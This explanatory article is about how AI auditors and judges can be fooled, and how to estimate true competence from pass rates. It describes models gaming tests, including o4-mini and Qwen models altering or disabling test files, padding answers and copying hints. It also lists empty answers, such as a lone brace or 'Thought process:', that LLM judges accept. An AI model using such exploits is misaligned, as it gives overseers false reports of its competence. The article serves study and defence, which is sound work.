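# Auditor pass rates: how an AI model can pass every audit without the competence, and how to build audits that prevent it

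## What a pass rate measures, and how it can reach 100% without competence

In AI evaluation, an auditor is anything that checks a model's work and returns pass or fail. It can be a one-line rule that looks for the right number at the end of an answer, a suite of software tests, a second language model (called a judge when it marks answers) or a person with a checklist. The pass rate is the share of audited outputs that the auditor accepts. Developers usually want to know the model's competence, which is the share of outputs that really show the behaviour the audit is meant to confirm.

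The two shares often rise and fall together, so people mistake one for the other. But a model can learn to get the auditor's pass without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking when it happens in training. A hacked model like this can have a pass rate near 100% while getting nearly everything wrong.

Low pass rates can also overstate competence. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents (language models that edit software on their own), has no hidden tests, and agents can add or alter the tests that decide whether they pass. Two judges therefore checked all 1,393 runs for empty patches, weakened tests and new tests that pass whatever the code does. Because of what they found, *TensorBench* treats Qwen3's 22.1% and Gemini 3.1's 31.7% pass rates as looser upper bounds on task completion than the other agents' scores.

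### Where an auditor can stand

How much damage an auditor's mistakes do depends on what happens to the verdict. In training, the verdict can be the reward, so that every update makes accepted outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works like this: a program compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the submitted code against tests. Thousands of updates then push the model towards whatever the program accepts, mistakes included. (Monitors, which look for signs of cheating instead of right answers, bring their own trouble once a model trains against them.)

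An auditor can also act as a filter that selects among finished models, or among checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model. *RSI-Master* (2026), which has AI agents run experiments to improve models, uses such a filter against cheating. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 reads each experiment's tool logs, datasets and checkpoint history, and scores from experiments that broke the rules cannot count in choosing the final checkpoint. Human experts recheck every violation it identifies, which should remove false alarms but does little about violations it misses. A filter doesn't change a model's weights, but it still favours models that benefit from its errors. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, one hacked model had a higher solve rate on word puzzles than its ancestor (0.645 against 0.530), but a lower score when speed also counted (0.207 against 0.245).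 A filter on solve rate would have selected the hacked model.

The remaining position for an audit is after the model is finished. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly rely on automated auditors before deployment, with one language model probing a candidate across many scenarios. A wrong verdict at this point misinforms its readers but doesn't change the model. If the developer retrains or swaps candidates until one passes, however, the audit becomes a filter or a reward.

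### How a verdict becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output earns a number, and training raises the probability of outputs that earned high numbers. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used version, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts, DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. With a pass/fail reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) writes the "advantage" of answer $i$ as

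$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Say two answers out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58, and the update makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the same effect more generally: when the answers in a group are alike, learning stalls. Correctness enters the formula only through $r_i$, that is, only as far as the auditor can recognise it.

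Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Oakland University's *Reward Hacking Demo* simulates this for model training. The optimiser has access only to a proxy score, not to the true quality of the answers. As its search grows stronger, it finds answers padded with flattery and extra words, which the proxy score overvalues.

### Passing and being competent

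An answer can be right or wrong, and an auditor can flag it or not, which gives four cases. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a solver that writes answers and an auditor that flags them, and assigned each case a value from the point of view of the person in charge. They intend the order of these values to matter more than their size.

| | Auditor passes it | Auditor fails it |
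|---|---|---|
| Competent output | True pass (value 1.0) | Good work rejected (−0.3) |
| Incompetent output | False pass (−1.0) | Caught (0.5) |

A false pass scores lowest, well below an error that the auditor catches and also below the 0.1 that a solver gets for declining to answer. The auditor's true-pass rate, $s$, is the share of competent outputs that it passes, and its false-pass rate, $f$, is the share of incompetent outputs that it passes. A model's pass rate is the average of $s$ and $f$, weighted by the shares of its outputs that are competent and incompetent. Papers differ in what they call a "false positive". Agarwal and colleagues use the term for good work that the auditor flags, while papers on judges mostly use it for bad work that the judge accepts, which is what $f$ measures.

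False passes arise in at least two ways. Sometimes the model tries honestly but gets the answer wrong, and the auditor misses the mistake. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports this for programming problems whose tests covered too little, where a model that attempted the problems honestly still had a high pass rate. In other cases, the model has learned what the auditor lets through. The log doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a patch remembered from training data, an answer copied from the prompt and a shortcut through shallow tests are all recorded as passes.

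The origin hardly matters when reading a single score. NIST, the US standards institute, takes this view of evaluations that models solve in unintended ways. It holds that breaching the evaluator's intent damages the measurement, whatever the model understood about it. But the origin matters a great deal for how $f$ changes during training. Suppose a test suite accepts one in ten wrong programs from a model that tries honestly. If training teaches the model to write mainly the kind of wrong program the suite accepts, $f$ climbs towards 100% even though the tests stay the same. So $f$ depends on the model as well as the auditor, and a value measured before training can be badly out of date afterwards.

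A learned exploit tends to show up as a change in how a model answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model rewarded in training by a GPT-4o judge. By the end of training, 59% of its answers to HotpotQA, a question-answering test, contained section headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained invented "Key context" sections, compared with at most 13%. An honest mistake wouldn't produce such a drift towards one style. The paper tested whether format had inflated the scores by reformatting answers without changing their content.

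### Rewarding the format of an arithmetic answer

An earlier, smaller experiment by the researcher who built the Wordle testbed shows the whole process. The researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model with about half a billion parameters, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Training sampled eight answers per problem, and the researcher evaluated the model on 50 problems every 20 steps. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer between two tags.

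One run rewarded only the tags. A second rewarded "lenient" accuracy, which gives credit if the right number appears anywhere in the response, including the working. A third combined the two, weighting lenient accuracy at 0.7 and the tags at 0.3. Throughout, the researcher also tracked last-number accuracy, which takes the last number in the response as the model's answer.

| Reward | Format compliance | Last-number accuracy |
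|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Lenient accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both combined | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

By the end of the format run, the auditor passed every answer, and the model had lost about nine tenths of its initial arithmetic accuracy. The researcher's explanation is that once almost every answer has its tags, rewards within a group no longer differ, leaving no training signal to protect accuracy. This explains the lack of recovery better than the fall itself. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, when accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060. Format compliance was still climbing to 0.968 during those steps, so GRPO still had reward differences to work with.

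Both measures rose in the combined run, although the researcher had predicted that the easier reward would crowd out the harder one. A reward with even a rough link to the right answer seems to have been enough to prevent the collapse in this set-up.

How far can anyone trust last-number accuracy, though, given that it is a mechanical rule as well? The researcher took 500 answers and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identify the final answer in each, after comparing it with hand labels on 50 answers. They agreed on 48, and the two disagreements turned out to be slips in the hand labels. The published counts imply that 140 of the 500 answers were right, a true rate of 28%. They also give $s$ and $f$ for last-number extraction, for the lenient rule, and for a strict rule that reads only what stands between the tags:

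| Extraction rule | Pass rate on the same 500 answers | $s$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 38.4% | 96.4% | 15.8% |
| Last number | 26.6% | 91.4% | 1.4% |
| Strict tag | 9.2% | 31.4% | 0.6% |

The model and its answers are identical in all three rows, but the pass rate varies by a factor of four. The strict rule almost never passes a wrong answer, but it fails most right ones because their tags are missing. The pass rate can therefore rise without the model getting more answers right. When the researcher trained on the strict rule, accuracy by that rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270 while format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890, so much of the gain may come from better formatting of answers the model would already have got right.

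The most accurate measure also wasn't clearly the best reward. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it got 46% of 50 test problems right before training on last-number accuracy and 32% after. That is a difference of seven problems, which is too few to rank rewards by. With sampled answers, its last-number accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5%.

All results in this experiment come from one seed, meaning one setting of the random choices in training. The collapse in the format run is probably not luck, because it is large and steady. The rise in the combined run is much less certain, because accuracy dipped to 0.223 on the way to 0.325, and the lenient run swung by about as much between evaluations. The format run also used different hardware from the other two, which is why its starting scores differ. Model size may matter too. Under the lenient reward, a model three times as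 large improved its format compliance from 0.230 to 0.398, while the small one almost stopped using the tags.

### When the auditor does look at the answer

The auditor in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) checked part of the answer itself, whereas the one in the format run checked only for tags. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. An answer was correct if every digit was right, but the auditor looked only at the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right final two digits, so a model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO on Qwen2-0.5B, the auditor accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, averaged over five seeds.

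The researchers planted the exploit before GRPO by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the auditor would reject. So the experiment is good evidence that training can amplify a hack the model already produces, but it gives little evidence about how often a model finds one unaided. Their simpler simulations suggest that the starting mixture matters. When hacks made up half of the accepted responses at the start, correctness fell throughout. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% correctness and reward rose together.

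Moya and colleagues also derived the condition under which hacks gain ground. For correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that kind of response more likely, and let $q$ be the share of hacks among accepted responses. If training follows the exact gradient and the auditor never rejects correct work, $q$ grows whenever

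$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term measures whether the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones, and it can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative and grows as hacks become more common, so the process can reinforce itself.

A model can also reach a perfect pass rate without exploiting the auditor. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which features of the request had decided the outcome. One auditor checked only the word "allow" or "block". The model already got that word right, so its reward reached 1.000 almost at once and 137 of the 150 training steps taught it nothing. The faithfulness of its explanations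 went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Another auditor gave credit for citing enough features to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. With that auditor, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, and its reward reached 0.940 while faithfulness fell to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when three had decided the case. Random errors in the auditor, by contrast, mostly weakened the learning.

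An evaluator who saw only the reward couldn't distinguish stagnation, padding and success. Moya and colleagues prove that a fuller log of the same run doesn't solve this. Their proof compares two possible cases for a training run, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The auditor returns the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same updates and the logs have the same distribution. Any alarm that works from the log must therefore go off equally often in the two cases. The proof assumes that the log holds no information about correctness beyond the auditor's verdicts. An evaluator can break this assumption with an independent check, which is a measurement of competence that played no part in training or selecting the model and does not share the auditor's errors. In the format run, last-number accuracy was the independent check. Without it,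 the record would have shown only a reward climbing from 0.438 to 1.000.

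## Calculating what a pass rate says about competence

An evaluator who knows how often an auditor makes mistakes can work backwards from a pass rate to the model's competence. Call the pass rate $P$ and the competent share of outputs $c$. The auditor passes a fraction $s$ of the competent outputs and a fraction $f$ of the rest, so

$$P = cs + (1-c)f.$$

Take an invented auditor with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, and an invented model that is competent on one output in five. Its pass rate is $0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.23$. To get back to $c$, subtract $f$ from both sides, which leaves $P - f = c(s - f)$, and divide:

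$$c = \frac{P - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.23 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.20.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. In medical terms, $s$ is the test's sensitivity and $1 - f$ is its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to LLM judges.

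Without the correction, a pass rate overstates the competence of weak models and understates that of strong ones. It equals competence only when false passes are as frequent as rejections of good work, which happens at $c = f/(f + 1 - s)$. That point is 50% for the invented auditor and 75% for the judge that Lee and colleagues use as their running example, which has $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$.

The three extraction rules from the arithmetic experiment had widely different pass rates, but putting each rule's own $s$ and $f$ into the correction formula gives the true rate, 28%, every time. The results had to agree because the same 500 labels supplied both the error rates and the true rate. In ordinary use, an evaluator measures $s$ and $f$ on one set of labelled outputs and $P$ on another, and the accuracy of the correction depends on how closely the two sets match.

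### Error rates that change under training

Suppose a developer now trains the invented model against its auditor, and the model learns a kind of empty answer that the auditor accepts. Competence falls to 0.02 and $f$ rises to 0.90. The new pass rate is $0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.90 = 0.901$. An evaluator who still uses the old rates would estimate competence at $(0.901 - 0.05)/0.90$, or 94.6%, when it is actually 2%. With the new $f$, the estimate is $(0.901 - 0.90)/(0.95 - 0.90)$, or 2%.

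| Invented example | True $c$ | $s$ | $f$ | Pass rate | Estimate from the old rates | Share of passes that are competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 20.0% | 83% |
| After training | 2% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 90.1% | 94.6% | 2% |
| $f$ reaches 1 | 2% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 105% | 2% |

Lee and colleagues show that their estimator stays unbiased when the test outputs are more or less accurate than the labelled ones, as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same. They defend that condition by noting that evaluators normally use one judge and one prompt for both sets. But even with the same auditor, the wrong outputs it receives can still differ between the two sets.

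Medical tests have the same problem, which researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio ($s/f$ here) was 3.8 in patients with high blood pressure and 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a comparable gap between two language models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's competent answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and its raw pass rate was 69.9%. Correcting that pass rate with Qwen's $s$ and $f$ gave an estimate of 24.4%, much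 less accurate than the raw pass rate. The correction also put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, with a confidence interval far from zero, when Gemma was about 5 points ahead. Both were off-the-shelf models, so the gap arose without anyone training them against the judge.

Published error rates rarely allow for this. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty auditors in RLVR and note that almost all the rates they collected come from fixed sets of outputs. For one auditor in their survey, $f$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the answers got stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter, so $s$ varied too. The choice of wrong answers matters just as much. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges that had balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 on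 a model's ordinary answers. One of these judges accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to 63% of problems.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured $f$ at every step of actual training runs. They distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of the output and so leave $s$ and $f$ constant, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the output that a model can learn to produce. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, using an auditor that systematically accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, $f$ was nearly 1 and almost every output earned the reward. True accuracy rose for a while, then stalled below the level reached with exact marking. With an auditor that accepted anything containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero, so the invented model's fall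 to 2% is plausible.

A low initial $f$ did not protect the models either. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the auditor accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial $f$, but $f$ still rose close to 1, and the models ended up worse than with the wider range.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a related quantity. An auditor marked answers against a list of criteria, and the paper tracked the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger judges would not have credited. In medical tasks with a weak auditor, that share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three model sizes. This is the share of passes that are false, which differs from $f$, so its rise could reflect a higher $f$, a change in competence or both.

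### Impossible estimates and upper bounds

Suppose $f$ in the invented example rises to 1.00, so that the auditor accepts every incompetent output. The pass rate becomes $0.019 + 0.98 = 0.999$, and the old rates give an estimated competence of $(0.999 - 0.05)/0.90$, or 105%. No model can be competent on 105% of its outputs, so the old rates no longer hold. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an estimate below 0 or above 1 appears when the chosen error rates could not have produced the observed rate at any true prevalence. A pass rate is a weighted average of $s$ and $f$, so under the old rates it must lie between 0.05 and 0.95, and 0.999 is outside that range.

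A pass rate inside the possible range does not show that the estimate is right. The pass rate of 0.901 was inside the range and gave a believable 94.6%, but the estimate was wrong by more than 92 points. Small samples can also produce impossible values by luck. A fully competent model should pass the invented audit 95 times in 100, but if it passes 97 times, the formula gives 102%. Luck is not a plausible explanation for 999 passes in 1,000.

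A very high pass rate can even set a ceiling on competence, without any knowledge of $f$. Failed outputs include at least the competent ones that the auditor wrongly rejects, so $1 - P \ge c(1 - s)$, and therefore

$$c \le \frac{1 - P}{1 - s}.$$

If $s$ is still 0.95, a pass rate of 99.9% means that at most $0.001/0.05$, or 2%, of outputs are competent. An auditor that fails 5% of honest work would have failed about 50 of 1,000 outputs from a fully competent model, but it failed only one. This upper limit is informative only when $P$ is above $s$. At a pass rate of 90.1%, for example, it is 198%.

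All of this assumes that $s$ has stayed at 0.95. If it has risen to 0.99, the ceiling is 10%; at 0.998 it is 50%, and at 0.999 there is no ceiling. Training tends to raise $s$, because a competent answer that the auditor rejects gets no reward, so the model learns to write its good answers differently. Egashira and colleagues tried an auditor that rejected every correct answer written in English. It failed nearly all correct work at first, but its rejection rate dropped quickly once Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. The ceiling is therefore most reliable when the auditor rejects good work at random, since a model can't learn to avoid that. In the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues, the auditor passed every correct answer, so $s$ was 100% and even a near-perfect pass rate set no ceiling.

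An evaluator who doesn't know $f$ exactly can still work with a range. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) used limits on the accuracy of early COVID-19 tests to calculate limits on how many people had been infected. For the invented model, suppose the evaluator trusts $s = 0.95$ but can say only that $f$ is between 0.05 and 0.90. The pass rate of 90.1% is then consistent with any competence from 2% to 94.6%. A good reason to believe that $f$ was at most 0.50 would raise the lower end to 89%, but that reason would have to apply to the trained model.

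### Sampling error and validity

A model with pass rate $P$ passes 100 audits out of 100 with probability $P^{100}$, which is below 5% when $P$ is under about 0.97. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have seen no complications in $n$ operations approximate the upper 95% limit on the risk as $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30. For 100 audits with no failures, this puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3%, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 97% or higher.

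That covers sampling error, the uncertainty from auditing only 100 of the outputs. Validity, or whether a pass is a sign of competence, is a separate question. On its own, the perfect record is not evidence about $c$. The invented model with 2% competence and a pass rate of 99.9% would get 100 out of 100 about nine times in ten. If $s$ were 0.95, a fully competent model would do so less than once in a hundred tries, so anyone sure of that value should find the perfect record alarming. Passing all of 10,000 audits would raise the lower limit on $P$ to 99.97%, but a pass would be no better a sign of competence than before.

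Confidence intervals around the corrected estimate have the same limitation. With $n$ audited outputs, and error rates measured on $m_1$ competent and $m_0$ incompetent outputs, Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{P(1-P)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-c)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \dfrac{c^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}.$$

The three terms cover the sampling error in $P$, $f$ and $s$. Suppose the evaluator of the invented model audited 1,000 outputs after training and had measured each old error rate on 200 outputs. The 95% interval around the estimate of 94.6% runs from about 91% to 98%. The true value is nearly 90 points below this interval, because none of the three terms accounts for the change in $f$.

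Even when the rates still apply, estimating them from too few labels can make the corrected figure very uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women surveyed (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from $f$, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

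### When good and bad work pass equally often

If $s = f$, the formula becomes $P = cs + (1-c)s = s$. The pass rate no longer depends on $c$, so a model that is always right and a model that is always wrong have the same pass rate. The estimator then divides by zero, and more auditing cannot recover $c$.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a similar case in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which gives a 95% interval of 0 to 3.7% for the rate at which it fails conversations. A human reviewer found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. This is a count of defects, not defective conversations, so it doesn't give $c$. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion. A language model also scored the quality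 of each conversation, but the gate did not use its scores, so it passed bad replies as well as good ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can bound the true defect rate from the gate's 0% without independent human data.

A gate like this can have a pass rate below 100%. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, every time because the agent hadn't responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent responded and the judge had written a note about quality. The 68% pass rate was therefore a fair measure of how often the agent responded, but it didn't measure the quality of the responses.

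A small gap between $s$ and $f$ is nearly as bad, because any error in $P$ grows by a factor of $1/(s - f)$. In the invented example this factor is about 1.1 before training and 20 after it. Even if the evaluator knew the new rates exactly, the sampling error in $P$ from 1,000 outputs would leave $c$ uncertain by 37 points either way, so the evaluator would need far more outputs. Fiedler's biology judge had a gap of only 0.094 for Gemma, and the estimate that used Gemma's own rates had an interval from 0 to 100%. Statisticians call $s - f$ Youden's index, and it also matters for training. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis of random auditor errors which predicts that a model learns at a rate proportional to $s - f$ when it is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative.

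### Adding an independent check on a random subsample

Evaluators can estimate $c$ without knowing $s$ or $f$ by drawing a random subsample of the current model's outputs and having someone establish which are competent without using the auditor's verdict. The competent share of the subsample is the estimate of $c$.

A small sample of outputs can expose a large error. Fifty outputs from the invented model after training would contain about one competent output, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 10% for the share of outputs that are competent. That rules out 94.6%. Four competent outputs in 200 would narrow the interval to between 0.8% and 5%.

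The subsample would also show the evaluator that $f$ had risen from 5% to 90%, because the auditor would pass about 176 of the 196 incompetent outputs among those 200. Four competent outputs are too few to estimate $s$ well, so anyone who wants to use the ceiling on competence needs to test the auditor on more competent work.

An evaluator can combine the labels with the auditor's verdicts on the remaining outputs. Fiedler tests a method called PPI++, which estimates

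$$c = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(P_{\text{rest}} - P_{\text{sub}}),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the competent share of the subsample, and $P_{\text{rest}}$ and $P_{\text{sub}}$ are the pass rates outside and inside it. If the subsample happened to contain unusually many passes, the second term adjusts for that. The weight $\lambda$ is roughly $c(1-c)(s-f)/[P(1-P)]$, which for the invented model is 0.81 before training and 0.01 after it. The method therefore ignores the auditor almost completely once its verdicts have become uninformative. For Gemma's biology answers it gave about 81% against the true 76.6%, though it still put Gemma's lead over Qwen at about 15 points when the real lead was 5.

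The subsample has to come from all outputs, including failures. Checking only the passes measures the competent share of passes, which is 83% for the hypothetical model before training, while the competent share of all its outputs is 20%. The two shares are almost the same when nearly every output passes.

The check must also make different mistakes from the auditor. A second judge that accepts the same empty answers will confirm the first one's false passes. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Human readers also miss defects. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators separately read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those one annotator had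 overlooked a real defect. A competence figure based on a single reader is therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

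## Finding the weak points a model in training will reach first

Many of an auditor's errors never matter in training, because the model never writes the answers that would trigger them. Training raises the false-pass rate only if the model produces an answer that shows no competence, the auditor accepts it, and the update makes similar answers more likely. An evaluator can measure the first two conditions before training starts and make a fair estimate of the third.

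A model's propensity for an empty answer is the share of its responses that consist of that answer. The answer's exposure is this propensity times the auditor's false-pass rate for the answer. Exposure times the number of responses in a training step is the average number of times a step rewards the answer.

Suppose a model writes 256 responses per training step. One empty answer makes up 2% of its responses, and the auditor accepts it 61% of the time. Another makes up 0.5%, and the auditor accepts it 90% of the time. The first earns $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 = 3.1$ rewards per step and the second $256 \times 0.005 \times 0.90 = 1.2$. We should therefore expect the model to learn to exploit the first answer sooner, although an evaluator who tested only the auditor would have prioritized fixing the second.

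### Judges that accept a colon as an answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which a model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding these answers.

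They then tried ten such answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a dozen judges and five sets of questions. Every judge had the correct answer in its prompt. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty answers 66.8% of the time and LLaMA3-70B 80.6%. GPT-4o and Claude 4 accepted them only 14.6% and 12.4% of the time on average, but some answers worked far more often. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 53.6% of the GSM8K problems, and Claude 4 accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a harder set.

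Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a lot when the judge only had to compare two mathematical answers. On GSM8K, it cut the average share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 87.6% to zero, but on open-ended reasoning questions it cut the share only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts was unreliable, lowering the 72B judge's overall average to 50.9% but raising the 7B version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Training worked best. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two judges on data that included 20,000 bare opening sentences labelled as wrong, both accepted fewer than 1% of the empty answers on average.

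Newer judges can still have the flaw in a narrower form. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems but almost no other empty answer, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each empty answer on at most 1.5% of problems. An evaluator could not have predicted this difference from the models' names and sizes, and so has to test the actual judge.

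### Testing exposure as a prediction

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. They used 14 patterns of empty answers, from stray symbols to bare claims that the answer is correct. They took 13 from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and one from Zhao and colleagues.

Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers by itself. Of 174,760 sampled responses, 19 fitted any of the patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such answers per step, about 70 times less than the lowest exposure of any pattern that a model later exploited first. So they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with empty ones so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. Across three seeds, each pattern was assigned each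 percentage once. This varied the model's propensity to write each pattern without changing the judge's errors.

The 36 main GRPO runs used seven judges. Four judges each marked a hard and an easy set of problems (24 runs), three more marked only the hard set (9 runs), and three control runs used a model without seeding. For 300 steps, the judge's verdict was the only reward. Every ten steps, the researchers checked 200 answers. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

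Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, none of them controls.

| Score calculated before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern top |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-pass rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-pass rate nor the highest propensity. All 12 runs started from just three fine-tuned models, so they are less independent than their number suggests. The false-pass rate also predicted well whether a model would exploit a pattern at all, which is an easier question. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a pattern that the model exploited had a higher exposure than one it did not 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-pass rate 93.7% of the time. Exposure was mainly useful for predicting which of several serious flaws the model would exploit first.

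It also gave a rough date. No pattern below 1.92 rewarded responses a step took off in the main runs. Above that, Lyu and colleagues fitted the step $t$ of the first exploitation to the exposure per step $x$ as

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x,$$

which is close to $t = 280/x$. The invented answer with 3.1 rewards a step should take off near step 90. A simple explanation is that a pattern needs a certain number of rewards before it spreads, so doubling the rate halves the wait. The exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they took off.

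Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded before training. In four of them, a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer's patch would. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern to take off in three of these four runs, while the false-pass rate predicted it in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had prevailed in the original run, another took off only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

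The other six runs contained only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different winners. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs, and exploitation always began within the predicted window, though before its midpoint. In two runs that closely resemble the invented case, a pattern with a propensity of about 2.1% and a false-pass rate of 0.61 beat one with a propensity of 0.4% to 0.6% and a rate of 0.90. The winning pattern took off at steps 60 and 50, while the fit had predicted 82 and 81.

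### How realistic is the seeding?

Seeding made exploitation frequent enough to study, but in the main runs seeded examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. No careful developer would use data like that, and the six runs with two patterns are closer to what happens by accident.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an accident can happen. The researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a solution file that sat next to a test file. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes changed the tests. The researchers then kept every example that passed its tests, which is a common way to clean such data. This filter could not remove the cheating, and about 1.2% of the roughly 15,600 remaining examples contained it.

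Two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini data before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by disabling the check in the test file. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning never did this and instead changed the puzzle's target number. So a little contaminated data can determine both whether a model cheats and which loophole it uses, as we would expect if propensity plays a large role.

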